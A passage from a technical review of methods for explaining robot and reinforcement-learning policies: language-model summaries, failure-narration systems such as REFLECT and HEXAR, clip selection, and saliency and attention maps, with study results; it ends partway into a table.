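Zhang and colleagues' explanations are local, whereas the SySLLM system in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) writes a policy summary, a short text on how a policy behaves overall. SySLLM has no surrogate model, and its language model works from a written record of the policy's runs.

1. The system runs the trained policy for a number of episodes, 50 in most of the tests.
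2. A program called a captioner turns each observation into words, such as "The agent is facing a locked door with a key to the left", and each action into a phrase such as "move forward".
3. The system stores the captions in order, along with the rewards and a label for each episode.
4. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo in the tests, receives this record together with a description of the task and instructions to summarise the agent's behaviour. If the record is too long, the model summarises it in parts and then summarises the summaries.
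5. The model writes several drafts, and the system picks one.

The drafts differ because the model's output is partly random. To choose among them, the system converts each draft Tᵢ into a vector φ(Tᵢ), a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then averages the vectors and measures how far each draft lies from the average:

c = (1/K) Σᵢ φ(Tᵢ), dᵢ = ‖φ(Tᵢ) − c‖

In an earlier version of the paper (2025), K was ten and the system chose the fifth-closest draft. The closest drafts tended to be too general, while the most distant ones included details that applied only in particular situations. This procedure compares the drafts only with one another, not with the record, so it cannot remove an error that most of them share.

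Admoni and colleagues tested SySLLM on nine agents in two sets of simulated grid worlds, MiniGrid and Crafter (a survival game modelled on Minecraft). In one MiniGrid task, an agent must find a key and unlock a door. The summary of a well-trained agent included the claims that it turns towards the nearest key or door and that it usually finishes in 15 to 25 steps. The agent's true average was about 20 steps, which supports the second claim. For the first, Admoni and colleagues cite the agent's 93% success rate and short episodes. Those figures show that the agent is efficient, but it could be efficient without always turning towards the nearest key.

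In a stricter check, six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched two minutes of video of each agent and wrote their own summaries from similar instructions. Admoni and colleagues split all the summaries into separate points and scored each comparison 1 for a match, 0.5 for a partial match and 0 for none. Across eight agents, the SySLLM summaries covered 84% of the experts' points on average, with a range of 69% to 93%. The experts then judged the points in the SySLLM summaries that they had not made themselves. On average, the SySLLM summaries received 84% of the available credit for correctness.

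The remaining 16% includes both outright errors and points the experts thought half right. All the experts rejected the claim that an agent "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles", which no video could confirm because it concerns what the agent attends to. The experts were comparing the text with behaviour they had watched for two minutes. A high score therefore means that the summary describes the agent's behaviour well, but it doesn't show what in the policy caused that behaviour.

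Admoni and colleagues also compared SySLLM with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, an established method that selects short clips of important and varied moments. They recruited 200 people online and kept 192 after checks on attention and speed. Each participant watched an agent do the key-and-door task for two minutes, then rated SySLLM's text summary and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV's video summary of the agent's behavior. Participants rated the text higher on all eight measures, including clarity, usefulness and perceived accuracy, and 75.5% preferred it.

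This comparison may have favoured the text. The participants had just watched the agent, so the clips showed more of the same behaviour, while the text added an interpretation. One participant wrote that the agent seemed to turn corners at random in the video and that the summary explained why, but the participant had no way to know whether that explanation was right.

The second task measured understanding more directly. Participants saw either a text or a video summary and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. Both groups did better than chance, with no significant difference between them. For one of the three agents, the text group was significantly more confident in its answers than the video group, but not significantly more accurate.

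Admoni (2026) acknowledges in *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents*, an overview of her doctoral research, that the more abstract and fluent a summary becomes, the harder it is to tell whether it matches the agent's behaviour. A reader can check "stopped at 14:02" against one line of a log, but to check "prioritises survival" they would have to decide what counts as evidence and then search every episode for it.

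### Why language models fill gaps with expected behaviour

In the ambiguous search states, GPT-4 described the engineer as being on a rescue unless the path indicated otherwise. The prompt described a game about rescuing victims, and a model trained on human writing tends to continue such a description with what rescuers normally do. When the data fit two policies, the model describes the more usual one. This also explains why GPT-4 scored respectably on rescue without the path, since the usual behaviour happened to be the true one.

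Zhang and colleagues had to correct other expectations by hand. GPT-4 assumed that rubble blocks the way, which it does not in this game, so they added a line to the prompt. They could do this because they knew the game thoroughly, but nobody could list every such assumption in advance for a robot in a busy hospital.

If the prompt leaves out the supply robot's uncertainty about its position in the corridor, the language model will probably write that the robot stopped for the person nearby. A template system makes the same mistake when a predicate is missing, but an engineer can trace the template's wording back to the predicates. The language model may also add that the robot was being careful or polite.

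More data can help. Lu et al. (2025), in *Mental Modelling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models*, found that language models show promise in understanding an agent when given a longer history of its behaviour, although their prior assumptions about optimal behaviour still interfere. Similarly, given 50 episodes from an agent that acted at random in the key-and-door task, SySLLM correctly described the agent's behaviour as unstructured.

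Expectations still affected the wording in Crafter, where the record covered only five episodes. One agent there also acted at random. According to its summary, the agent tries to make tools without "understanding of prerequisites" and fails to learn from past failures. This may describe its actions accurately, but a reader would picture a poor player, when the agent was not trying to make anything.

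In *Do LLMs Explain or Remember?*, a workshop paper from August 2026, Suntharamoorthy, Betten and colleagues tried to separate what a language model takes from the data from what it already knows about the task. They asked three language models to explain 44 failures of a trained policy in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, using the last steps of each run. They then repeated the test with the game's name removed and the state data reversed in the prompt. Lunar Lander is widely discussed and documented online, so a model that relied on memory should do worse once it could no longer recognise the game.

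When the game was hidden, explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5 and Meta's Llama 3.2 became less correct but, by the study's measures, more helpful and concise. Explanations by DeepSeek-R1 became more correct. GPT-5 also scored the explanations, with human-written ones as the standard for correctness, and one of the researchers read through the results as a check.

Suntharamoorthy and colleagues take this as consistent with GPT-5 and Llama 3.2 drawing on memorised knowledge, though they call the differences modest and note that they may not have disguised the game well enough. Removing the name "Lunar Lander" also removes useful information, such as that the craft should touch down slowly and upright, so a model might do worse without it even if it had been using the data all along. Knowledge of a task helps a language model turn numbers into a sensible explanation, but it misleads the model when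 a policy does something unusual, which is what people most often want explained.

### Training the model or giving it tools

Some researchers train a language model specifically to explain policies. *Translate Policy to Language* (Yang et al., 2026) rewards the model during training with scores from a second network that estimates how people would judge each explanation. Human and machine evaluators predicted the agent's decisions more accurately from these explanations than from those of models trained by standard methods.

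A language model can also run tests on the policy and report the results. In *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025), one language model reads the user's question and picks a suitable tool. One tool calculates how much each feature of the state contributed to an action. Another breaks the expected return into parts to show which rewards the agent expects and when. Others simulate what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A separate language model then explains the output in words.

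For the workshop robot, a system of this type could answer "Did you stop because of me?" by changing "a person is near" to false and rerunning the policy. If the robot still stops, the person's presence was not necessary for the stop, regardless of what a language model would have predicted.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on a simulated industrial process in which a learned policy controls two pumps to keep the water in four tanks at the right level. With a few examples in its prompt, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions. Some questions, such as what would happen under a simple on-off controller, required the system to write a new control program. Two other language models checked that program and helped correct it, which greatly reduced failures.

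Those figures measure whether the system ran the right test. Kim and colleagues assessed the final explanations only by discussing examples, so it is unknown how often the language model misdescribed a correct result. The system also needs access to the policy network and a simulator for testing alternatives.

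## How are single runs and failures narrated?

When a robot drops a pot of water, the people nearby want to know what went wrong this time, which a summary of its policy's usual behavior won't explain. The robot's recording of the run may show the cause, but it is hard to read because a few minutes of work can produce a thousand camera frames, along with joint angles, status messages and sometimes sound, all arriving at different rates. Narration systems turn the recording into short lines of text, and a language model uses these to write a story or a failure report.

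### From a recording to a failure report

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, introduced an influential early system of this kind. It works in six steps:

1. An object detector finds the objects in each camera frame, and a depth camera gives their positions. Fixed rules turn the positions into relations. For example, an apple counts as inside a bowl if more than half of the apple's measured points lie within the bowl's outer shape. The result is a *scene graph*, a list of objects, their states and the relations between them.
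2. A sound-recognition network compares each burst of noise with a list of labels and picks the closest.
3. The program keeps a frame as a *key event* if the scene graph has changed, if a sound has started or stopped, or if the robot has just finished a step of its plan. It writes each key event as a line of text with a time.
4. It also makes a shorter summary that contains only the scene at the end of each step.
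5. A language model, GPT-4, reads the short summary and answers yes or no to whether the robot achieved each step.
6. If a step failed, GPT-4 receives every key event up to that point and explains the cause. If all the steps succeeded but the task still failed, GPT-4 looks for a mistake in the plan.

In one simulated run, a robot had to boil water, but the check at 00:44 found no pot on the burner. The key events included an empty gripper and the sound of something dropping at 00:36, so GPT-4 could report that the robot had dropped the pot on the way. A report based only on the short summary would have included the fact that the pot was not in the gripper, but not the reason.

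Liu and colleagues tested the system on 100 failures in a simulated household and 30 failures of a real arm in a toy kitchen. Human evaluators judged whether each explanation was correct and informative. An execution failure is a step that went wrong, such as a dropped pot, while a planning failure is a wrong plan, such as putting the pot on one burner and lighting another.

| Version | Simulation, execution | Simulation, planning | Real arm, execution | Real arm, planning |
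|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full REFLECT | 88% | 84% | 69% | 79% |
| Without the step-by-step check | 47% | 61% | 44% | 71% |
| Short summary only | 77% | 72% | 56% | 71% |
| Language model writes the summary | 56% | 58% | 38% | 64% |
| Without sound | – | – | 50% | 79% |
| Ordinary image captions | – | – | 6% | 36% |

The real-arm percentages imply 16 execution failures and 14 planning failures, so a ten-point gap is only one or two cases. The drop with ordinary captions is too large to be chance. A caption such as "a robot is holding a bowl in a kitchen" leaves out whether the fridge is open or where the apple is.

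The explanations also helped a language model plan recoveries. In simulation, it wrote a successful plan for 79% of execution failures when given an explanation, compared with 42% without one.

None of these results concerns a learned policy. The simulated robot followed a list of ready-made actions, and a person steered the real arm by remote control, imitating a robot following a plan. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that the system is less effective on failures of low-level control, because its summaries contain objects and relations but little about movement.

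### Which moments enter the story

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing*, added the state of the robot's own body to the record. Their system, RONAR, writes three summaries of each key event: what is near the robot, what its joints and wheels are doing, and where it is in its plan. A language model combines these with the narration so far and adds the next sentence or two. Users can choose alerts only, a plain account, or a version with part names and numbers for debugging.

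RONAR selects key events with a simple rule. Frame i becomes a key event if either condition holds:

Σₖ [N(λₖ) + N(xₖ)] > 80, or sᵢ ≠ sᵢ₋₁

Here λ is the amount of motion in the camera image, x is the movement of the robot's base, camera and arm, and N rescales each of them so that only above-average values count. The sum resets after each key event. The second condition is met when the robot moves to a new state in its task program, for instance from "go to the table" to "pick up the cup".

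Wang and colleagues recorded 70 runs of a mobile robot doing four household jobs, such as putting a cup in the sink, and compared the selected frames with the times when failures occurred.

| What triggers a key event | Frames kept, out of about 1,018 | Failures with a kept frame within 1.5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Movement only | 22 | 19% |
| Change of task state only | 12 | 57% |
| Both | 30 | 62% |

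The full rule skips the moment of failure in 38% of cases, although later frames may still show the result. Most of the successful selections depend on named states in the task program, which engineers wrote by hand. A vision-language-action model that maps images directly to motor commands may have no such states, and a narrator that relied on movement alone would skip the moment of failure in four out of five cases at this threshold.

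With GPT-4o as the language model, RONAR explained failures about 11% better than REFLECT. The comparison somewhat favored RONAR, because the robot had no microphone and REFLECT had to run without sound. RONAR also did 19% better than a version of itself that used only camera images. In one run, the robot's arm was caught on a chair outside the camera's view. Most people who watched the video thought the robot could not find the sink, but RONAR's text mentioned the extended arm and warned of an obstruction.

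### Vision-language models that judge the video

Many newer systems give the video frames directly to a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. For *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols*, Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 5,202 recordings of a real two-armed robot, most of them failures. Annotators sorted the failures into four types: a wrong plan, a wrong gripper position or angle, a gripper that opened or closed wrongly, and human interference. The researchers then trained an eight-billion-parameter model, ViFailback-8B, on most of the data and tested it on 500 other recordings.

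| Model | Detected whether the task failed | Named the type of failure | Score for explaining the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 41% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, before training | 90% | 37% | 52% |
| ViFailback-8B, after training | 98% | 91% | 84% |

The last column is GPT-4o's rating of how well each explanation matched a reference text. The general models usually noticed that something had gone wrong but often misidentified the problem. The first column overstates how well they detected failures, because 445 of the 500 test recordings were failures and a model that always answered "failure" would score 89%.

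At least 17 of the 22 tasks used to test ViFailback-8B also appeared in its training data, which included 95 of the dataset's 100 tasks. In *FailBench*, Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) tested 13 models, including ViFailback-8B, on 2,197 attempts from 14 independent sources. The models only had to decide whether each attempt had succeeded. The score was balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on successes and accuracy on failures, so guessing would score 0.50.

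The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.77. ViFailback-8B scored 0.59, below the 0.675 of the general model it was built from, because it labelled almost everything a failure. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a model of the same name on about 36,000 artificially produced failures with step-by-step reasoning. It also scored below its base model, 0.596 against 0.639, on the sources it was not designed around. Specialist training seems to teach a model to recognise the failures in a particular dataset more than failure in general.

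How well a model judges the outcome of a run depends more on the visual evidence required than on which robot is in the recording. The models did well when they could judge the outcome from which object had moved, such as when the robot picked up the wrong one, but badly when success depended on contact, such as whether a peg was fully seated. No model scored above 0.60 on recordings of real assembly work in which people steered the robots by remote control. A failure report for an assembly robot could therefore start from the wrong outcome.

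These systems can still be useful on the robot they were trained for. Zeng and colleagues used ViFailback-8B to monitor a VLA on three new tasks with the same kind of robot and to draw corrections, such as arrows, on the camera image. The success rate rose from about 51% to 73–75%, with 63 attempts for each version. This is good evidence that the corrections worked, but it doesn't show that the model had identified why the VLA failed, since "move left" can fix a grasp regardless of why the gripper went too far right.

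### Three ways to organise the explainer

The simplest design gives one language model all the logs and asks it the user's question. This needs little preparation, but the relevant log line may be one among thousands. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) compared this design with one that sends each question to a specialist.

The home-assistance robot has five components, each with its own explainer. The navigation explainer is a language model that reads filtered navigation logs. The explainer for asking people for help uses a causal model to work out what would have had to be different for the robot to succeed. The speech explainer has a single template, for when the robot runs out of time to finish a sentence. When a question arrives, a selector first checks whether a component failed or the plan was invalid. If so, it calls the matching explainer. Otherwise, a language model chooses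 one based on the question.

In a studio apartment, Love and colleagues staged 20 situations with the real robot, such as an obstacle in its path or a charging cable that blocked autonomous driving. They used three versions of each instruction and three wordings of each question, which gave 180 explanations per design. Three of the researchers marked the explanations without knowing which design had produced each one.

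| Design | Named the root cause | Included a false statement | Right on both counts | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One language model reads all the logs | 73% | 28% | 66% | 7.9 s |
| All five explainers answer and a language model merges the answers | 92% | 32% | 67% | 10.1 s |
| HEXAR picks one explainer | 97% | 7% | 93% | 1.7 s |

The merged explanations usually included the right cause but often added an invented one. When the robot could not drive because it was charging, the merged explanation correctly mentioned the charger but also said the plan was wrong. The planning explainer had produced a fault because the system requested one, and HEXAR avoids this error by not making that request.

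The test suited HEXAR in some ways. Each staged situation belonged to one component that already had an explainer, and the selector picked the right one 179 times out of 180. Faults that spread across several components would be harder. All three designs used a fairly small language model, phi-4, and a stronger one might process the full logs better. The single model was competitive on navigation and planning, and fell behind mainly on asking for help, where HEXAR had the causal model.

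A third design finds causes without using the language model. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025) describes a care-home robot that runs on behaviour trees, hand-written branching plans that engineers also use for assembly robots. Whenever the robot changes action, the software adds a row to a causal log with the time, the new action and the conditions that triggered it. For example, the robot might offer a resident named Alberto the menu because it recognised him, he had not ordered food and he had no therapy session due.

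To answer a question, a program finds the latest matching row, looks up a prepared phrase for each entry and joins the phrases with "because". Meta's Llama then rewrites the sentence for a resident, a relative or a technician. Unlike Hayes and Shah's method, this one does not need to search for a pattern across many states. The causes are the conditions in the branch that the program actually took, so the explanation should be faithful before Llama rewrites it, as long as the prepared phrases are accurate.

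When a language model rewrites a robot's explanation, it can add claims that the robot's log does not support. Galeas and colleagues asked 30 people, mostly staff of a university electronics department, to choose among four rewrites of each explanation. About 72% of their choices were for the version Llama wrote when given both the question and the asker's role. For a relative who asked about the menu, all 30 chose a sentence in which the robot "saw that he had not eaten yet". The log recorded only that the man, Alberto, had not ordered food. In a care home, such a sentence could lead a daughter to conclude that her father was missing meals.

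In another case the robot was wandering in search of something to do, and 87% preferred an answer suggesting that it might remind a resident about medication, which the source sentence did not mention. Galeas and colleagues say their design keeps the facts correct, but they did not score the rewritten sentences against the log. They tested people's preferences, recognition of the asker's role and similarity to human-written explanations. Showing the original sentence beside the rewrite would at least let readers notice additions.

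### Tracing a false statement to its source

In a system with separate stages, an engineer can trace a false statement to the stage that caused it. If the text summary doesn't support the statement, the language model added it, as with the invented planning fault and the missed meal. If the summary supports it but the recording contradicts the summary, perception failed. Perception errors partly explain why REFLECT's accuracy on execution failures fell from 88% in simulation to 69% on the real arm, since the simulator supplied perfect object labels and the real arm depended on detectors that made mistakes.

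Sometimes the summary matches the recording, but neither contains the cause of the failure. A robot without a microphone cannot record the sound of a falling cup, and a log of joint angles won't include the object detector's confidence unless someone saved it. Better language models cannot fix this kind of error and may hide it by supplying a plausible cause.

Vision-language models make errors harder to trace because they go from pixels to sentences without a readable summary in between. In one of Navasardyan and colleagues' recordings, a robot drops an apple on the way to a bowl, and the bowl is empty in every later frame. Google's Gemma 4 reported that the apple was clearly visible inside the bowl and judged the attempt a success. A reader can't tell from the text whether the model misread the image or wrote what usually happens at the end of such a task.

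The wording of a question can also change the answer. Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *Which Hand Was Late?*, simulated a robot that turns a key with one hand while pushing a door with the other. They asked a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL 8B, whether a particular hand had acted too late. The model separated the cases almost perfectly with one phrasing but did no better than chance with another on the same images. Its internal activity contained the information both times, so the error arose in producing the answer, not in perception.

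### What a narrator cannot tell from the recording

Suppose a learned policy reaches for a bowl and closes the gripper three centimetres short of it. A good narrator can report the miss, the time and the distance. But the policy may have misjudged the bowl's position, or it may have located the bowl correctly and closed the gripper too soon. Both faults produce the same video and joint angles. Under Zeng and colleagues' scheme, an annotator would probably record a wrong gripper position in either case, which is a fair description of the scene but doesn't identify the cause.

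The two faults need different repairs. Recalibrating the camera might fix a misjudged position, while more demonstrations of when to close might fix a premature grasp. If the robot has a separate program that estimates the bowl's position, an engineer can log the estimate and compare it with the true position. A VLA need not compute this estimate as a separate number, and HEXAR's approach of querying the responsible component doesn't help when one network does everything.

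An engineer could tell the two explanations apart by slowing the arm down and running the task again. If the policy closes the gripper after a set time, the arm will have covered less distance by then and the gap will grow. If the policy has the wrong position for the bowl, the gripper should close in the same wrong place as before. With only the original run, the narrator can't make this comparison.

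A controller's own account of a failure may also be wrong. In *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), general-purpose AI models attempted robot manipulation tasks and then described what had gone wrong. The study treats these descriptions as useful hypotheses that may not give the true causes.

Some causes don't show up in any sensor's data. Bonin and colleagues demonstrated this with a door that opens only if the push exceeds a hidden force while the key is turned. When the hand with the key is late, the push ends before it can have any effect, so the recording doesn't show whether it was strong enough. They calculated that no method could use the recording to distinguish pushes that were strong enough from those that weren't better than chance, and none of the sensors they tried did noticeably better.

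They then replayed 386 failed attempts with corrections, allowing two tries for each. A procedure that always diagnosed a single cause repaired 211. A more cautious procedure checked only whether the two hands had acted at the same time and made the matching correction. If that failed, it corrected both the timing and the force. It repaired 297, as many as a procedure that was given the true cause.

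## What can pictures and videos of a policy show?

A video of a robot at work shows its behaviour without giving reasons, so it cannot give invented ones. Viewers have to work out the rule behind the behaviour themselves. Their conclusions depend on which minutes somebody selects, because they can watch only a few. Other pictures represent the policy more directly. A saliency map marks the parts of an input image to which the policy's output is most sensitive, and a diagram can show the policy's rules or the robot's next movements.

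### Selecting clips by the cost of a mistake

Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, introduced the best-known selection method, and Admoni and colleagues later compared SySLLM's text with clips from its diversity variant. The method looks for states in which a wrong action would cost the agent a lot. It measures the importance of a state as the gap between the policy's highest and lowest Q-values there:

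I(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a) − minₐ Q(s,a)

Suppose the supply robot in the corridor can drive on, turn aside or stop.

| State | Q(drive on) | Q(turn aside) | Q(stop) | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty corridor | 9.0 | 8.8 | 8.7 | 0.3 |
| A person steps out | −20 | 5 | 6 | 26 |

The summary would show the second state. In the empty corridor even the worst choice costs only a little time, whereas driving on towards a person would be a disaster. The program builds the summary as it goes:

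1. It runs the policy in simulation, for 50 games in the tests, and calculates the importance of every state.
2. It keeps the five most important states so far. When a more important one turns up, the least important of the five drops out.
3. It saves a clip of 40 steps around each of them, ending ten steps later, so that viewers see both the lead-up and the result.
4. After each pick it ignores the next 50 states, which prevents overlapping clips.

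The five most important states may be five nearly identical close calls. The variant HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one already in the summary and replaces that one only if the new state is more important. This lets less important but different situations stay in the summary.

Amir and Amir tested both versions on the video game Ms. Pac-Man, using three agents trained for different lengths of time. Forty people recruited online watched clips of two agents, with the score hidden, and picked the one they would want to play for them. Their odds of picking the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS clips as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. In a second experiment with 48 people, the odds were about four times as high with the diversity variant as with the original when the two agents were closest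 in skill, but the variant made no significant difference for the other pairs.

Clips from the start of play were worst when the agents differed most, apparently because the best agent took more risks early and looked reckless. People's confidence did not reliably reflect their accuracy. In one comparison, they chose significantly more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random ones but felt no more certain, perhaps because viewers cannot tell what a short summary has left out.

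### Critical states, and policies without Q-values

Pac-Man had at most four moves in that version of the game. With more actions, the lowest Q-value can become meaningless, because an agent that rarely tries an action learns little about its value. In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) trained three agents on a version with nine actions and found that two were biased against some of them. They subtracted the second-highest value instead of the lowest, which gives importances of 0.2 and 1 for the two corridor states. But if turning aside were exactly as good as stopping, the importance would be zero, even though driving on would still hit the person.

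A robot arm that can move by any amount in any direction has no list of actions to compare, and a policy trained by imitation usually has no Q-values. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, offered a definition that covers both cases. A state is critical if the policy strongly prefers a few actions there, which means that its entropy falls below a threshold t:

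H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) < t

Entropy is low when the policy puts nearly all the probability on one action and high when it spreads the probability evenly. (For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum.) Entropy identifies critical states only if training has encouraged the policy to act randomly where the choice hardly matters. Otherwise the policy may strongly favor one action in every state, and every state will look critical. When Q-values were available, Huang and colleagues found it more reliable to compare the highest Q-value with the average.

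They tested the value-based version in a simulated highway, seen from above, with 60 people recruited online. Two learned policies crashed about equally often, once in 700 steps and once in 640, but the less-trained one failed in some simple traffic situations. Participants saw each policy either in ten critical states, in random states or in a one-minute drive. They then said how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen the critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the less-trained policy. They also trusted that policy less, but the difference was not significant.

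An earlier experiment with 72 people suggests that viewers can overlook what a set of critical states leaves out. Huang and colleagues put together sets for the game Pong by hand and built a different error into each. Trust dropped sharply when a set showed the policy making a wrong move, but not when the set left out a kind of situation that the policy should have treated as critical, such as a ball coming from above. Yet a missing situation may be a better warning than a visible mistake. A supervisor who sees ten sensible critical states for a hospital robot, none of which involves a wheelchair, would have to notice that wheelchairs are missing.

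A developer can compare two robots by showing how each behaves in the same situation. *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries* (2023) selects situations by how far the two robots' behaviour diverges, so it does not need a list of discrete actions.

### What clips of rare crises leave out

Someone who watches five emergency stops in a row may conclude that the robot brakes for people constantly, even if it does so only twice a week. Participants in Amir and Amir's study justified their choices by citing single events, and the researchers recommend that summaries convey how often each state occurs.

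The summary also leaves out routine faults. Suppose the supply robot cuts corners in a way that slightly inconveniences people, with a penalty of 0.3 each time. After 1,000 corners the penalties total 300, more than eleven times the 26 at stake in the near-collision. But no single corner is important enough to enter the summary, so a manager could approve the robot because of its excellent emergency stops and then get complaints every day.

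Summaries of important moments can also make different agents look alike. *I Don't Think So* (2021) points out that these moments, such as escaping a danger or reaching the goal, are often the same for every agent. Two agents that handle them similarly will have similar summaries even if one is far better overall.

Other selection rules choose less dramatic clips in order to cover more of the agent's behavior. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses several measures of what is interesting to choose clips within a fixed viewing budget. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) aims for a summary that includes the agent's weaknesses as well as its strengths. A simpler precaution would be to print the frequency of each situation beside its clip and add a few clips chosen at random.

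### How a saliency map is computed

Clips show what a robot does in a situation, but not which part of the situation it responds to. In the corridor, a worker may want to know whether the robot stopped for the person or for the reflection on the floor behind them. Greydanus and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, tried to answer such questions for game-playing agents by disturbing the image a little at a time:

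1. Feed the policy an image I and record f(I), the list of raw scores it gives to the possible actions.
2. Blur a small patch of the image around one point and leave the rest alone. Call the result I′.
3. Run the policy on I′ and measure how much the scores have changed: S = ½‖f(I) − f(I′)‖².
4. Repeat this for patches across the whole image, and colour each point according to its S.

Suppose the robot's scores are 2.0 for stopping and −0.2 for driving on. Blurring the person changes them to 0.8 and 1.4, so S = ½(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0. Blurring a patch of wall changes only the stopping score, to 1.9, so S = 0.005. The person therefore appears bright on the map, while the wall is dark.

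*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts perturbation methods of this type with gradient methods, which calculate how much a tiny change in each pixel would affect the output. Gradient maps are faster because they do not need a separate run for every patch, but they require access to the network's internals, while perturbation maps need only the scores.

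Even a correctly computed perturbation map can mislead, for several reasons:

- Blurring a clear stretch of floor leaves it looking like a clear stretch of floor. The map cannot show that the robot drove on because the way was free.
- If the policy would stop for either a person's legs or their shadow, blurring one of them changes nothing, and neither lights up.
- A blurred patch may look like nothing in the training data. The policy may be reacting to the strange blur and not to the loss of what was there.
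- The formula counts changes in the scores of all actions, including ones the robot was never going to take. *Explain Your Move* (2019) narrows the map to what is specific and relevant to the chosen action, and its human tests, in chess, favoured the narrower maps.

### Testing what people conclude from the maps

A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that a policy is sensitive to, but people have to infer why those parts matter. In the Atari game Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and a ball that gets through a gap, or tunnel, can destroy many bricks from behind. Saliency maps of trained agents often highlighted the area around the tunnel, which suggested that the agents had learned to aim for it.

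Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested claims based on saliency maps by using versions of the games that they could edit. If an agent responds to tunnels, the highlight should follow when the tunnel is moved sideways, but it did not do so reliably. The highlight depended heavily on where in the image the tunnel was, so the agent had not simply learned to look for tunnels. They concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but do not explain behaviour on their own.

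In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps for image classifiers depend at all on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that reflects the network's learning should then change beyond recognition. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same map, which mostly traced the edges of objects.

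Huber and colleagues ran this check on the maps they used for Pac-Man. The maps depended on the learned numbers, but too little on those in the layers nearest the output, which turn the features detected in the image into a value for each action. As a result, the maps could not properly distinguish reasons for going left from reasons for going right. Huber and colleagues describe the check as a basic prerequisite, since a map can pass it and still misrepresent the policy.

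### Do maps help when people watch clips?

Clips of an agent's behaviour might work better when combined with maps of which parts of the input the agent is sensitive to. Huber and colleagues trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One received the normal score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one lost extra points whenever a ghost caught it. Each of 133 people recruited online saw one of four kinds of video, then judged which of two agents played better and named the objects that mattered most to each agent.

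| Video | Better agent identified | Score for naming objects |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 54% | 1.5 |
| Random clips with saliency maps | 65% | 0.7 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips | 70% | 2.5 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips with saliency maps | 71% | 2.6 |

Guessing would identify the better agent 50% of the time. The object score added points for right answers and subtracted points for wrong ones. The choice of clips made a clear difference. The maps did not significantly improve results on either task, although the rise from 54% to 65% was close to significant. With random clips, people who saw maps were worse at naming objects, but Huber and colleagues tested only for improvements, so they did not establish whether the maps did harm.

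People who saw the maps wrote somewhat better descriptions of the agents' strategies, mainly because more of them realised that the agents responded mostly to the area right around Pac-Man. This difference was not significant either.

In a shorter account of the study, Huber and colleagues suggest that the maps helped so little partly because highlights that shift during a video are hard to follow. Most participants did not mention the highlights when justifying their answers, and one wrote that they did not know whether to prefer an agent that "looked" around the board or one that focused on a small area. Viewers also have to work out how a highlighted object in a game or a corridor affects what the agent does over the next minute, whereas a highlight on a zebra's stripes in a photograph makes immediate sense. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement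 Learning Agents* (2022) pairs HIGHLIGHTS clips with a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards instead of a map.

### Attention maps of vision-language-action models

Most pictures of what a VLA responds to are attention maps. The model divides the camera image into patches. When it computes an action, each of its layers gives every patch a weight that controls how much information the layer takes from that patch. Developers lay these weights over the image as a heatmap, which takes almost no extra computation because the model already calculates them.

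Recent papers often use such heatmaps to argue that a new training method works. *ReconVLA* (2025) describes a robot told to put a watermelon into a yellow bowl. The older model's attention was scattered and the robot failed, while the new model's attention settled on the watermelon. *A³-VLA* (2026) reports that its model's attention concentrates more consistently on the named object than that of two well-known VLAs, π0 and π0.5, in simulated and real-world tasks. *WorldGuide* (2026) claims "high interpretability" on the grounds that attention in simulated tasks falls on grippers, handles and bowls.

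These pictures show that focused attention coincided with success in the chosen examples. Scattered attention may have caused the failure with the watermelon, but poor training could equally have caused both the scattered attention and the failure. The picture also depends on which attention weights the developer plots. The heatmaps in *AimBot* (2025) come from a single attention head in the model's first layer, out of roughly a thousand heads in a model of that type.

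In *GRAF-VLA*, Agrawal, Stefanidis and Iosifidis (2026) measured how much this choice matters. Their own method multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which indicates how strongly the action would respond to a change in that weight, and keeps only the positive results. It sums these over all the steps in which the model, Evo-1, turns random noise into a series of movements. To test a map, they hid either the patches it ranked highest or all the others while the robot acted. If the map is faithful, the robot should fail in the first case and succeed in the second. The table gives success rates in two sets of simulated manipulation tasks, Meta-World and LIBERO.

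| How the patches were ranked | Meta-World, top 10% hidden | Meta-World, only top 30% visible | LIBERO, top 10% hidden | LIBERO, only top 30% visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 65.8% | 12.6% | 84.5% | 4.8% |
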